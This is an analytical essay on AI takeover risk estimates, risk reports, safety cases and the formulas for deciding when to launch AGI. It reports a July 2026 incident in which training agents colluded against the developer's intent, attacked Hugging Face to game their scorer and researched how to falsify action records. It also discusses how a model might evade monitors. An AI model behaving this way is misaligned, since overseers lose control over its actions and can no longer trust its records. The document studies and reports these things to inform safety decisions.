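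EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives Christiano's longer-term estimate, a chance of near 50% over three years if the AI companies fail to take proactive steps. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 21% a year, which fits what he told Patel about developers who take no precautions.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some count only extinction while others include takeovers that people survive, the періods range from a year to a century, and some estimates assume that developers will take precautions. But people also disagree about the facts, above all about how soon AI will be capable of taking control. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view because of hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and METR's findings on the pace of progress at Anthropic,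 both of which are evidence about capability. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with him about how hard alignment is and still given a far lower estimate for this decade.

Averaging the published figures would therefore make little sense, but a board can use them to check its own estimate. If its safety team arrives at 0.1%, the team should be able to identify the step where it is much more optimistic than Christiano and give its evidence for being so.

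### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because of flaws in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Much of their effort went into getting round a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

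The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests.

The 1,200 were a small minority of all the agents that OpenAI launched, and those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible exercise. But of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could find them well behaved and learn nothing about how they act in a group.

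In the four-step estimate, the incident is evidence that a system's goals can be wrong in a way that matters, because the agents understood a limit and crossed it. It also raises the estimated chance that nobody notices, because developers rely on those records to see what their agents have done. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May.

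The incident is much weaker evidence that AI would try to take control. The agents were trying to pass a test. Where METR saw them reason about falsifying records, they meant to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found no case where they meant to deceive a person. This could be misdirected diligence, which better tests and clearer instructions might fix. But according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A far more capable system with that habit might seize whatever it needed to secure the score.

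METR's investigation can't settle which reading is right, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Amodei instead relies on a forecast. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast combines the misalignment seen in July with abilities he expects later, so it can be no more reliable than his prediction of those abilities.

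The investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact the report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), which METR had not seen and did not check.

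Companies would have to record such incidents systematically to learn how often they happen. METR has called for this, and for deeper investigation of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies while preparing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Calculating an incident rate also requires the companies to disclose how much work their agents did without incident.

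### Risk reports

In a risk report, a developer explains how its models could cause a catastrophe, what evidence it has and how large it thinks the risk is. Anthropic published its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as an exercise in October 2025. The report assessed the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

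The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to a blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models now score too high on its best tests for the results to be informative. It also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he was sceptical of such reports at first but now values them because Anthropic has revealed alarming things it didn't have to.

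The misalignment section is a more elaborate version of the four-step estimate. A reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains how it works. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model weakening safety research, planting flaws in its successors or copying itself to outside computers. It classifies misalignment by whether it has already been seen or may be hidden, and by whether it appears everywhere or only in certain situations. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies a few terms and argues that most of them are low.

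One of Anthropic's arguments is that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm many times, that many of these attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, and that Anthropic would catch at least one and respond. If monitors catch 20% of attempts and the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 89%. But a model that could tell where the monitors were would act only where there were none, and more attempts would not make it more likely to be caught. So the argument depends on Anthropic's central claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Much of the evidence for that claim is that Anthropic hasn't seen them do it. The guide's author finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but welcomes the attempt to put them in this form. Anthropic became less confident in part of its case after the Hugging Face incident.

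METR's main criticism of the August report was about how Anthropic presented a figure close to its warning threshold in the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

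A board can be misled in the same way. Suppose the limit for q is 1% and the safety team's estimate is 0.9%, with a range from 0.2% to 4%. The directors need to see the range as well as the estimate, because the estimate is below the limit but much of the range is above it.

An outside review also depends on what the reviewers could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's later work on the pace of research used extensive internal data, but METR still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, working only from the published findings, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

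Earlier reports had more basic weaknesses. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 edition, the reviewers doubted the survey evidence because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. They also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument did not cover.

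### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A risk report gives a developer's view of its models over some period, while a safety case supports a single decision by arguing that a particular system, with its safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case divides that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions, so that a critic can challenge a specific part of the argument.

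Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), write that an AI developer can argue mainly that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted even though it could cause one. A developer might eventually also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has good reason to trust. Inability is the easiest to show for a weak model but becomes hard to sustain for an AGI, so the case for launching one has to rest mostly on control and trust, where the evidence is poorer.

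Showing that a system is very unlikely to fail takes many tests. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, at that confidence, a rate below one in a thousand. The tests would also have to resemble the real launch, and no developer can safely give a system thousands of real opportunities to take over the world.

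Other industries have learned to make operators show that their systems are safe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to have a safety case accepted by a regulator before operating. But a safety case can become a formality. Fourteen people died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe and looked for documents to support that conclusion.

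There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to launch. It has the best access to the evidence and gains the most from launching, while everyone else shares any loss, which may be permanent. If critics had to prove danger instead, a lack of evidence would count in favour of launching, and the developer would have a reason not to look for any.

If this burden required strict proof, it would amount to a ban, because nobody can prove an AGI safe. A workable rule sets a maximum q in advance, specifies the evidence needed to show that a launch meets it, and has someone other than the launch team judge the case. The objection that careless rivals would ignore a ban is a reason to accept a higher risk, but it doesn't change how large the risk is. A developer that can't meet the standard can say so openly and argue that waiting would be worse, so that its board knows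 it is voting on a gamble.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Even convincing evidence may not stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) will fail to deter developers. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. Holding back therefore gives no protection from a rival's mistake, and a warning shot doesn't reduce the prize for winning.

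OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by letting outside investigators in before its own inquiry had finished, and it later paused some of its work twice. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for calling on the industry to slow down, and said every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for competitors to do the same.

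Most of this is compatible with Tan's claim, because a company can admit evaluators without giving up its lead. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence against it, because the company lost time, but they were short. The pace of development stayed high. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's November findings alongside the appeals for restraint. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own chief executive. METR compared the company's pace since October 2025 with an earlier period, so much of the acceleration came before the incident.

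The incident is also a weak test of Tan's claim, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. A disaster that killed thousands of people might have a much greater effect, particularly on governments. Tan argues that making developers liable for unsafe launches, or making the winner share the prize, could remove the incentive to launch recklessly. A disaster might persuade governments to impose either measure. Tan's claim is also weaker if second place is worth more than he assumes, and Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence implies that it is for states.

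## Calculating whether to launch now or wait

A developer must weigh the danger of launching too early against the danger of letting someone less cautious launch first. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) calls this the AI deployment problem. A developer with an estimate of q can compare the two dangers in a short calculation if it also makes numerical estimates about its rival.

### The formula and a worked example

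Score a catastrophe as 0 and an aligned launch of one's own as 100. Launching now is worth (1 − q) × 100. If the developer waits, either the rival launches first, with probability r, or the developer makes its own later and safer launch:

Value of waiting = r × (value of the rival's launch) + (1 − r) × (value of one's own later launch)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the developer launches now, 10% if it launches after the delay, and 30% if the rival launches. Launching now is worth 80 and launching later is worth 90. The value of the rival's launch depends on how good or bad the developer thinks the rival having an aligned AGI would be. If that outcome scores 60, the rival's launch is worth 70% of 60, or 42.

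Waiting is then worth 42r + 90(1 − r), which is 90 − 48r. If r is 10%, waiting is worth about 85, which is better than launching. If r is 30%, waiting is worth about 76, and launching is better. The break-even probability is 10/48, or about 21%. It rises to about 29% if the rival's aligned AGI scores 80, and falls to about 11% if the rival's AGI scores 0, which makes losing the race as bad as extinction.

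The table gives the break-even value of r for other assumptions about the rival, with the developer's own risk kept at 20% if it launches now and 10% if it launches later. Launching now is the better choice when r is above the figure shown.

| Score for the rival's aligned AGI | Rival's q is 10% | Rival's q is 20% | Rival's q is 30% | Rival's q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
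| 60 | 28% | 24% | 21% | 17% |
| 80 | 56% | 38% | 29% | 20% |
| 100 | Never | Never | 50% | 25% |

In the bottom row, the developer doesn't mind who wins, but it should still launch if a much more dangerous rival is likely to go first. In the top row, the rival's q makes no difference, because someone who thinks losing is as bad as extinction has no reason to care whether the rival is careful. This suggests that the score may be flawed.

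The same formula gives a break-even value for q, the developer's own present risk. If r is 25% and the rival's aligned AGI scores 60, waiting is worth 78, so launching now is better only if q is below 22%.

### What a score for the rival's success means

A score of 60 for the rival's aligned AGI is a strong claim, even if it sounds like a mild dislike of coming second. The usual way to interpret such scores, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, is to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. A director who gives a score of 60 should be indifferent between the rival's aligned AGI for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of their own aligned AGI and a 40% chance of catastrophe. A director who gives a score of 80 would accept a 20% chance of catastrophe to avoid the rival's AGI. A director who gives a score of 0 would accept a 99% chance of catastrophe for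 a 1% chance of winning, and few people who call defeat "existential" would sign a statement saying so.

The scores also follow from W and D, which measure gains and losses from today's position. In the earlier example, W was 100 and D was 2,000, so the distance from catastrophe to victory was 2,100. If a rival's aligned AGI would leave the developer no better or worse off than today, that outcome scores about 95 out of 100 (2,000/2,100). For a score of 60, coming second would have to be a loss of 740, more than seven times as large as the gain from winning. The worse a catastrophe is, the closer the score for a safe second place comes to 100.

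An adviser can also build the score from separate judgements. Suppose the adviser sees a 15% chance that a rival with an aligned AGI would impose lasting rule, and scores that outcome at 50 and second place otherwise at 95. The average is about 88. If the rival is 60% likely to launch during the delay and its q is 30%, waiting scores about 73 and launching scores 80. If the rival's q is only 10%, waiting scores about 84. So launching can score higher even when losing the race is far less bad than extinction, but in this case the argument depends on showing that the rival is more dangerous.

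### When losing equals extinction and the rival is sure to win

If the rival's success scores 0 and r is 100%, waiting is worth 0. Launching is worth (1 − q) × 100, which is more than 0 for every q below 100%. The calculation therefore favors launching even at a 99% chance of catastrophe, and safety evidence could change the decision only by showing that catastrophe is certain.

Tan reaches a similar result for a race between two developers. A catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so the expected harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting conditions, in which developers launch even though they expect to end up worse off.

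In the notation used here, Tan's developer compares (1 − q) × 100 with (1 − q) times the score for the rival's success. If the rival is certain to launch at the same level of risk, launching first is better whatever q is. Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system is safer. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason this developer has to launch first, because its launch would replace a riskier one.

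The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on assuming that the rival will launch anyway. Suppose losing is still scored the same as extinction and a later launch still has a 10% risk. If r is 90%, the developer should launch now only if its present q is below 91%. If r is 50%, the limit is 55%. Scoring the rival's success above extinction also restores a limit. If that score is 80 and the rival's q is 30%, the developer should not launch if its own q is above 44%, even when the rival is sure to go first.

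*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, and describes both ends of this range for competing states. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway chooses to pause. When both sides fear the other's lead more than catastrophe, both race. The first case deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a state confident of its lead has the least excuse for rushing.

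### Deciding month by month

A board can usually decide each month whether waiting one more month is worth the risk, rather than choosing between launching today and waiting for one fixed period. Suppose q is 20%, a month of safety work would cut it to 19%, and the rival has a 3% chance of launching during that month. The rival's q is still 30%.

If the rival's aligned AGI scores 60, waiting a month and then launching is worth 0.97 × 81 + 0.03 × 42, or 79.8. Launching now is worth 80, so it is slightly better. If the rival's aligned AGI scores 80, waiting is worth 0.97 × 81 + 0.03 × 56, or 80.3, so waiting is slightly better. The two choices are equal at a score of about 68.

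The general rule compares the gain from waiting with the loss. The gain is the month's improvement in safety multiplied by the chance that the developer still gets to use it. The loss is the chance that the rival launches multiplied by the value of the developer launching now minus the value of the rival's launch. With a score of 60, the gain is 0.97 × 1, or 0.97 points, and the loss is 0.03 × 38, or 1.14 points. With a score of 80, the loss is only 0.72 points.

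The differences are small, but each point equals one percentage point of catastrophe risk. They also change over time. If the score is 80 and the monthly figures stay the same, the board should wait nine months, until q has fallen to 11%. By then its own launch is worth 89, and waiting another month would risk too much. This plan is worth about 81.1 at the start, even with a 24% chance that the rival launches first.

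A constant 3% monthly chance that the rival launches is unrealistic for a developer with a clear lead. If the rival cannot launch for three months, the developer can wait that long without being overtaken, and should do so as long as safety work is reducing the risk. If the monthly chance then jumps to 10% and the score is 60, the best plan is to launch at the end of the third month, when q is 17%. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead.

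The philosopher Nick Bostrom also sees advantages in this kind of pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that a frontrunner can use up its lead on extra precautions without a new regulator or enforcement system, and that the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A board that overestimates its lead could therefore wait past the point at which it should launch under the rule.

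Looking only one month ahead can also mislead. If a decisive safety test will be ready in three months, the first two months of waiting may look worthless on their own, so the board has to value all three together. Bostrom describes the opposite danger, in which decision-makers say "not today" each time a new launch date arrives. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing.

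### How quickly safety work has to reduce the risk

Bostrom gives a formula for the best length of delay. He measures value in years of life, and in his version the cost of waiting is that people die before they can benefit from superintelligence. But the formula has the same form if the cost is the chance that a rival launches first. Let h be that monthly chance, g the rate at which safety work removes the remaining risk, and v the value of the rival's launch as a fraction of 100. The best delay in months is:

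t = (1/g) × ln[q(g + h) / (h(1 − v))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative answer means launching at once. Suppose q is 20%, h is 3% and the rival's launch is worth 56, so v is 0.56.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each month | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | About 4 months |
| 10% | About 7 months |
| 20% | About 6 months |
| 50% | About 3½ months |

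Bostrom found the same pattern in his own version. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress finishes the work quickly. A board that argues for a long delay therefore has to show that its safety work is reducing the risk. In this example, any delay is worthwhile only if the work removes more than about 3.6% of the remaining risk each month.

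Nobody has measured that rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) derives a figure from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If development continues at full speed, the group expects AI to take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. It thinks strict safety rules could cut this chance to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to achieve that reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk.

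With 8.3%, the formula above gives a best delay of about six and a half months if the rival's success scores 80, and about three months if it scores 60. If it scores 0, the developer should still launch at once. But the 8.3% is no more reliable than the 40% guess it is based on.

Bostrom and Gan disagree about when a pause does the most good. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the weeks or months after an AGI-ready system exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He advises moving quickly to that stage and pausing there, often for months or a few years. In Gan's main scenario, pausing at the very beginning is best, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and early knowledge also loses value. When Gan assumes that research productivity triples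 and half the early knowledge fades, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

Part of the disagreement is about when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's model, AI causes a catastrophe only if a launch goes wrong, while in Gan's it can happen at any point during development or internal use. Gan's model is still relevant to a board that has a finished system and can no longer choose an early pause, because running a powerful model is itself dangerous. Each month of waiting removes some future risk but adds some present risk. About 16 months into Gan's scenario, the risk added exceeds the risk removed, so a pause increases the total. A developer that delays its launch while its staff keep using the system freely may therefore gain much less than the formula suggests.

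### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes r depends only on the rival, but the developer's choice can change it. If the rival has been copying the leader, a pause slows the rival down too, as in Mueller's fast-follower case. The rival may also hurry if it sees the leader preparing to launch.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a third possibility. In this model of three competing companies, restraint by one doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from speeding up. A rule binding all three would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. A developer that believes this model should not expect its own delay to reduce r. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) goes further by treating stopping as a choice for every company, since all of them share the risk from the most advanced system. A full treatment therefore needs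 a game in which both rivals make this calculation.

Advisers can also overestimate r by counting every case in which the rival catches up, even though a rival that catches up faces a similar decision and might also wait. If the rival has a 50% chance of catching up during the delay, and a 50% chance of launching if it does, r is 25%. With a score of 60 for the rival's success, the break-even is 21%, so launching is slightly better than waiting at an r of 25% but would look far better at 50%.

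Waiting might also bring an agreement, a possibility that launching now rules out. Suppose r is 30% and the score is 60, so that waiting is worth 75.6 and launching now is better. If the rivals agreed during the delay to hold back, the developer would have time to reduce its q to 5%, and its launch would be worth 95. Waiting becomes the better choice if the chance of such an agreement is above about 23%. That chance may be optimistic between hostile governments, but it is less so between two companies under the same regulator.

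Scoring an aligned launch at 100 assumes that the danger is then over. In the main scenario, Gan similarly assumes that the risk ends once a top-level AI is built and still under control. But the rival could still launch a misaligned system a few months later. The developer's AGI might help stop that launch, or the rival might rush because it had fallen behind. An adviser who argues for launching first to prevent a worse launch should explain how doing so would prevent the rival's.

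A delay can do harm besides giving a rival time to launch first. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Work may move to less careful developers or into military programmes. Chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so capability jumps when it ends. Most of his examples concern pauses that governments impose or campaigners demand, so they are weaker objections to a company delaying one launch by two months.

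The inputs are uncertain too. If the rival's success scores 80 and r could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the value of waiting ranges from about 87 down to 76. Launching scores 80, so the better choice depends on where r falls in that range. A board should find the input that changes the answer and try to improve that estimate, rather than argue about the others.

### Option value

A developer can't undo a launch, but if it waits, it can still launch next month unless the rival has gone first. Being able to decide later, with better information, has a value of its own, which economists call option value. The basic formula leaves out option value because it assumes the developer will launch after the delay no matter what it learns.

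Suppose the safety team thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 2% from launching now, 1% from launching after the delay and 3% from the rival launching. If it is hard, the risks are 38%, 19% and 57%. The averages are 20%, 10% and 30%, as before. With r at 25% and a score of 60 for the rival's success, launching now is worth 80 and waiting 78, so launching now seems right.

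Now suppose a test could reveal whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, the developer should launch at once, which is worth 98. If it is hard, the developer should wait, which is worth about 67, compared with 62 for launching. The average is 82.6, which is 2.6 points more than launching without the test. If the test takes a month, during which the rival has a 3% chance of launching, the plan is still worth about 81.4. That is better than launching immediately, which is itself better than a fixed delay.

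A poor test is worth much less. If it detects the hard case only half the time, the plan is worth about 80.1, barely more than launching immediately. If a misaligned system can recognise the test, the month is wasted. The test also has no option value if the board would launch even if the system failed it.

In Bostrom's more detailed model, the developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the developer runs a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so the tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one but good at exposing a very dangerous system. The best policy sets the launch time according to the test results. It usually leads to a short delay, which grows longer after repeated failures. Testing raises the expected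 value in every scenario, sometimes by bringing the launch forward.

Some information comes only from using a system. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, in which time reveals the dangers, from learning by doing, in which wider use reveals them. Learning by doing may be faster, but it risks irreversibly spreading something harmful. They think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this a month before the Hugging Face incident, though that incident also did little damage.

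This suggests a middle course between launching and waiting. A developer can expand a system's permissions in reversible steps and learn from each one. But the method stops working at the first irreversible step, and the developer may not know in advance which step that is.

### Expected value when the stakes are extreme

Expected value gives a board a consistent way to weigh a small chance of a terrible outcome against a large chance of a good one. Calculating it requires people to state how bad they think each outcome is. Rules that ignore probabilities work poorly for this decision. For example, choosing the option with the least bad worst case doesn't help, because catastrophe is the worst case of both launching and waiting.

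One objection to using averages is that they suit choices people repeat, such as an insurer's thousands of policies, while humanity gets only one chance to survive. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with a small bonus to make the average favourable. The usual reply is to keep the method and change the scores, since a doubled life may be worth less than twice as much to the person living it. When Bostrom did this, the best delays became longer, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The score for a rival's success already reflects the director's own caution, because it was set using the gamble described above.

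Extreme scores are harder to deal with because they make the answer depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can check. Suppose an adviser thinks a rival's permanent rule would be far worse than extinction and scores it at −900. The break-even value of r falls from 11% to about 1.4%. At −9,900 it is about 0.14%, so even a remote chance that the rival goes first would justify accepting a 20% risk of catastrophe today. An opponent of launching can push the answer the other way by assigning a huge value to future generations.

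That second argument has a less obvious result in a race. If D is enormous compared with everything else, a safe second place scores almost 100, so the better choice is whichever has the lower total chance of catastrophe, regardless of who wins. In the worked example, launching has a 20% chance of catastrophe, and waiting has a lower chance only if r is below 50%, so launching can still be the better choice even when D is enormous.

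The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the value of the future should dominate in this way. Harris reports in *Summary* that Thorstad considers preventing extinction important, but not overwhelmingly so if the risks are severe, and thinks the case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower. This is because a lower risk means a longer expected future. If humanity has a 20% chance of extinction every century and survives this one, it can expect only about four more. With a 1% chance, it can expect about 99. Surviving AGI is therefore worth most if the world afterwards is safe. People who expect an aligned AGI to end most other dangers can accept Thorstad's point and still think the stakes are vast.

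Another objection is that the probabilities are too uncertain to multiply. Tan cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that standard calculations fail when catastrophic losses have no clear upper limit and their probabilities are deeply uncertain. The expected loss may then depend almost entirely on the worst and least understood cases. Tan concludes that society should err on the side of delay, because the losses from delay are finite and recoverable, unlike ruin.

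This argument is convincing for humanity as a whole, which loses only time if everyone waits. It is less convincing for one developer, whose delay may let a more dangerous rival launch. Tan assumes that a developer that comes second loses almost everything, so the losses from waiting are recoverable only for society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer an alternative for regulators who don't trust their own probabilities. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result across all the ways a company might learn about a technology's dangers and a range of possible company motives. That rule is a limit on how fast the company can expand the technology, which regulators adjust as new evidence arrives. Regulators can set the limit without knowing what the company knows, but they need authority over the company. A government can therefore use this rule more easily than a board facing a foreign rival.

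A board can at least set a maximum q that applies whatever score it gives the rival's success. The formula could then no longer justify a launch with a 99% chance of catastrophe. But if the rival is certain to launch, keeping to the limit can increase the risk. If the maximum is 10%, the developer's own risk is 20% and the rival's is 30%, keeping to the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. A developer that breaks its limit for this reason needs strong evidence for both the rival's launch date and the rival's q, because anyone who simply wants to launch can make the same argument.

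## Deciding whose gains and losses count

The value of launching or waiting depends on whose lives the board counts. Suppose two directors agree that launching today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Even without a rival, the one who counts only people alive today may want to wait eight months, while the one who also counts future generations may want to wait 29 years.

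### The case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes the average person has about 40 years left. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this to the critics' frequent comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

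He supposes that aligned superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability q of killing everyone at once, it gives each person an expected (1 − q) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if q is below about 97%.

A smaller benefit lowers the limit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, launching would raise life expectancy only if q were below 33%. The 97% limit also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If one person in a hundred got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be about 54 years and the limit about 25%.

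### How long people alive today should want to wait

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's richer models, people can wait while safety work reduces the risk, but some of them die before they can benefit. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% die each year.

If q is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, a year's delay cuts q by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so the delay lowers the share who survive by about two points. The gain and loss almost cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months.

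Bostrom then adds three refinements. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the centuries they might gain are worth less and the best delay grows. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the best delay shrinks. It grows again if extra years lose value as a life gets longer. The table gives some of his results. Each column after the second adds one refinement to those before it.

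| q today and share of the risk removed each year | Years of life only | Future years discounted by 3% | Life also twice as good | Extra years also lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20%, 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 20%, 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, 1% a year | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
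| 50%, 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, even with the refinements. That is fair when safety work is fast. When it is slow, the best choice can change from launching at once to waiting decades and back again, depending on how people value distant years. Launching at the best time can also still be very dangerous. In the last column, people who start at 50% and remove a tenth of the risk each year should launch when the risk, q, is still about 21%.

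His practical advice comes from a model in which safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, drops to 25% for the next year and then falls further. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for about 16 months.

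Bostrom sums up this advice to hurry and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The advice assumes that an AGI is safe during the pause before launch, and Gan's model of danger during internal use gives a reason to doubt that.

### Conflicts between the old and the young

An average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict of interest between younger and older people. If the risk q starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's basic formula is about four years for someone with 60 years left. Someone with eight years left should want to launch immediately, even if q started at 50%. Directors and heads of government are usually older than most of the people they would put at risk, so their personal interests favour an earlier launch.

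Bostrom notes that sick and poor people also have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner. He considers the opposing view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and the young have the stronger claim, which would make the best delay considerably longer. He rejects this view because old age seems unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

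### The deal that kills 97% of people

Bostrom says in a footnote that q can also stand for the share of people who die. A reader replying online used this to construct a deal with the same expected value, in which someone kills 97% of humanity for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly better than 40, but almost everyone would call the deal monstrous.

The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than this deal for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors of the deal can have children and rebuild, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive.

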